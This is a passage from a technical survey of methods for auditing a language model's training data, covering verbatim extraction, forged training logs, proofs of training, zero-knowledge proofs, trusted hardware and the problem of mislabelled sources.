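A data owner who planted nothing in their data may have to rely on extraction, which means prompting the model to reproduce text it trained on. Shi and colleagues used extraction to test FlexOlmo. Zhang and colleagues accept it as good evidence of training on a passage if the passage is long and unpredictable and a short prompt makes the model produce it. A model that had never trained on the passage would be very unlikely to produce it, because a huge number of other continuations would be plausible.

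Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what such a completion shows:

1. They trained models of GPT-2's design, with up to 2.8 billion parameters.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of its training documents and collected the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly.
3. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data.
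4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and repeated the test.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also deleted passages that shared shorter runs of tokens with the sequences, about 1% remained. Some sequences had survived as near-copies or in fragments, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on a model with a billion parameters, notes that much of the memorised text was software licences and other boilerplate.

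A model's ability to complete a long, unusual passage is good evidence that the passage or something close to it was in the training data, but it does not show which source the text came from. For example, the model might complete a newspaper article because a blog reprinted it, even if the developer never collected anything from the newspaper's own site.

Liu and colleagues also showed how a developer could evade a search of the training data. They fine-tuned models on data constructed from a target text, such as short fragments of it, until the models could complete the text. They did this for six texts, and a standard search found none of them in the training data because no shared run of tokens was long enough. A developer could then truthfully report that the search had found no match. But constructing the data required the original text, so taint tracking would have given every fragment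 the owner's label.

### The same weights from different data

An auditor with the weights can calculate the model's loss on any text, but cannot determine from the weights which data produced them. In the one-weight model, w is 6 with or without B's value, and it would also be 6 if the training set were just 5 and 7. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) make the same argument about neural networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. If a developer could have reached the same weights with or without an owner's data, an auditor cannot prove from the weights alone that the developer has unlearned it.

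The developer might also provide a log of the weights at each step and the batch used to compute the next weights. Thudi and colleagues show that a developer can forge this log without changing the model. For example, the developer could replace the earlier batch of three documents in the log with three others whose gradients have the same average.

To find a replacement batch, the researchers drew many random batches that did not contain the document and kept the one whose update was closest to the original batch's. On a small network for handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, the forged updates produced weights that differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. Larger batches make forgery easier because the average of many gradients varies less from batch to batch. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to verify what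 the developer did.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) reply in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that a careful auditor could detect the known forgeries by recalculating the training steps. Recalculating an honest step also gives a slightly different result, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In tests on four small models, forgeries that replaced every example in a batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than those from honest steps at standard precision, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a lower-precision number format.

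The reply is weaker when the forger needs to replace only one example. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the error from forgery was sometimes no larger than the error from honest training. This matters most to the owner of a single document, because developers of large models commonly use low precision and much larger batches. Auditors may also struggle to choose how much error to allow. An auditor who measured an error of 10⁻⁸ on one kind of processor might reject a genuine log from another kind, where Suliman and colleagues found differences of up to 10⁻⁶.

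Suliman and colleagues also describe a stricter position, from Baluta and colleagues, that auditors should accept no error. Existing forgeries would always fail this test, which an auditor can run if they have the original hardware and software and turn off the settings that vary the order of calculation.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, data points that imitate a given gradient become vanishingly rare as the allowed error shrinks, so a forger who draws data at random will almost never find one. But if another owner holds an exact copy of the document, the forger can swap the owners' names in the log. The two copies have exactly the same gradient, so the swap leaves no error for an auditor to detect.

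### Proofs of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make forgery harder by restricting the developer's choices before training begins. The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, the code, the settings and checkpoints saved during training. The method works as follows:

1. The developer computes a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the data changes. The hash, combined with a number the developer chooses, determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swaps one document for another, the new hash gives a different order that no longer fits the checkpoints.
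2. The auditor tests a sample of the data from each segment of the run. Models briefly overfit to the text they have just trained on, so their loss on a segment's data should be unusually low at the next checkpoint.
3. The auditor retrains a few segments and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints.

If the auditor samples 1% of the data, the new checks require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. In experiments on GPT-2, they detected invented checkpoints, transcripts spliced together from two runs, and segments that left out some of the declared data.

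Undeclared data is harder to find because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. Retraining a segment can reveal the data, but only if it was added in that segment. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so an auditor who retrained two at random would have a 1 in 9 chance of finding an addition made in only one. A large addition may also cause a suspicious jump in the weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which may involve very little data. The auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to confidential data and weights. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, because much of the data is generated during training.

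*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step instead of occasional checkpoints. Each entry contains fingerprints of the batch and of the model before and after the update. A chain of signatures prevents anyone from altering an earlier entry unnoticed, and the system replays randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded update. An auditor can ask whether a particular sample was used or left out. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

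Random replay is good at catching widespread cheating. If the system replays 1% of steps, a developer who cheats on 500 steps has about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of escaping detection, but one who cheats on a single step has a 99% chance. The practical version also depends on a signing program that runs on the developer's own machine and is scrambled to prevent tampering. Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot copy, change or imitate this program.

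Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust, because they let a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on one produced the other. Auditors can then request further calculations on both. But this kind of proof is slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If it took a full second and the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a million updates of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 22 years.

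*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also says that proving the full training of a large language model would take too much computation. In its narrower proof, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. For the operations the researchers measured, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a proof does not identify the training data, but a marker test needs only the losses on a list of candidates. An owner could therefore run the test on a model whose weights are secret, and the developer could not change the weights after learning the marker.

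### Training inside protected hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program can run without interference from the machine's operator. The processor can sign a report that identifies the program. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can believe the report without trusting the developer.

In *DLBOX* (2025), Hur, Kim and colleagues consider a hospital that lets a start-up train a model on its medical images. The start-up wants to keep its training code secret, but malicious code could copy the images into the weights for the start-up to decode later. DLBox runs the code in protected hardware and releases the model only if the code altered all the images in the same way, calculated every example's loss in the same way, and updated the weights only by combining the resulting gradients. DLBox slowed training by about 4% on average.

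DLBox blocks several known ways to smuggle data out, but it does not provide noninterference. Hur and colleagues say fully preventing leaks is infeasible because a useful model has to depend on its training data. Viewed as a declassification policy, DLBox's rules control how information may enter the released weights but don't limit what someone can later extract from those weights.

Language models need more memory and computing power than early protected hardware offered. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines a protected Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor that has its own protection. The system produces signed reports about data preparation, pretraining, fine-tuning and use of the model. It fingerprints each record as the training program reads it, so a developer cannot show the auditor one dataset and train on another. Common operations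 took less than 11% longer with the system. The guarantee excludes side channels, such as timing differences that reveal a signing key. It also excludes physical attacks on the hardware, which is a serious omission if developers audit themselves on machines in their own buildings.

Very large training runs use thousands of processors, and not all of them have this protection. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore proposes fine-tuning on ordinary hardware while recording evidence, then recomputing parts of the run inside a protected processor.

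### Which guarantees a record can support

A reliable record allows an auditor to check many of the guarantees from earlier sections, but each one also depends on something the record does not contain:

| Guarantee | What the record can show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | Each expert trained on only one restricted domain | Correct domain labels, and proof that the running system enforces access policies |
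| Exact unlearning | The developer retrained without the listed data | A complete list of the owner's material |
| Differential privacy | Training limited each gradient and added enough noise | The number of records that contain the owner's material |
| Voting certificates | Each model trained only on its own part of the data | A limit on how many examples an attacker could have changed |

A log of one run cannot establish noninterference, so the auditor also has to know which program ran. If protected hardware confirms that the program had no access to B's files, noninterference holds for every possible version of B's data. The same check has to cover the filters, tokenizer and gating method, since any of them could carry an implicit flow from B.

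Differential privacy depends on random noise, and a developer might secretly add too little to get a better model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which a protected processor generates the noise and updates the weights. An ordinary graphics processor computes the gradients, and the protected processor checks a random sample of them by recalculating them.

A record could also give outside auditors the data order and checkpoints that influence methods such as MAGIC need.

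A valid training record can still be incomplete. If it starts from an existing base model, it covers only the fine-tuning. A developer could also train on undeclared data first and present the result as the starting weights. To cover the model's full history, the record must begin from verified random weights. Even then, it may omit runs that the developer discarded. Choi and colleagues' protocol lets developers choose part of the random seed so that they can try several runs. A record could therefore pass every check even if a restricted document had affected which run the developer kept.

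### When the labels are wrong

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the developer cannot invent or alter the dataset being certified, and notes that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. A hash can prove that the developer used a certain file, but not who wrote the file or whether the developer had permission to use it. If someone uploads a newspaper's article to a blog under an open licence without permission, even a perfect training record will list the text as openly licensed. A paraphrase or a teacher model's summary of the article would cause the same problem, and an auditor could not detect either by searching for the article's fingerprint.

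Guarantees about a named source therefore depend on correct labels from the start. Separate experts and exact unlearning both miss copies that nobody has identified as the owner's. Integrity guarantees also depend on labels, because a poisoned page labeled as trusted enters the trusted domain, and the record will show it as trusted.

Guarantees that cover any small number of records are less exposed to this problem. If a voting certificate covers any 20 changes, 20 poisoned examples can't change the answer, even if they all have trusted labels. Differential privacy likewise limits the influence of each record, no matter who owns it. But the newspaper wants a guarantee for its whole archive, and the auditor has to count the records that contain its articles to convert the limit per record into a limit for the archive. Unlabelled copies make that count too low, so the promised limit is stricter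 than the guarantee supports.
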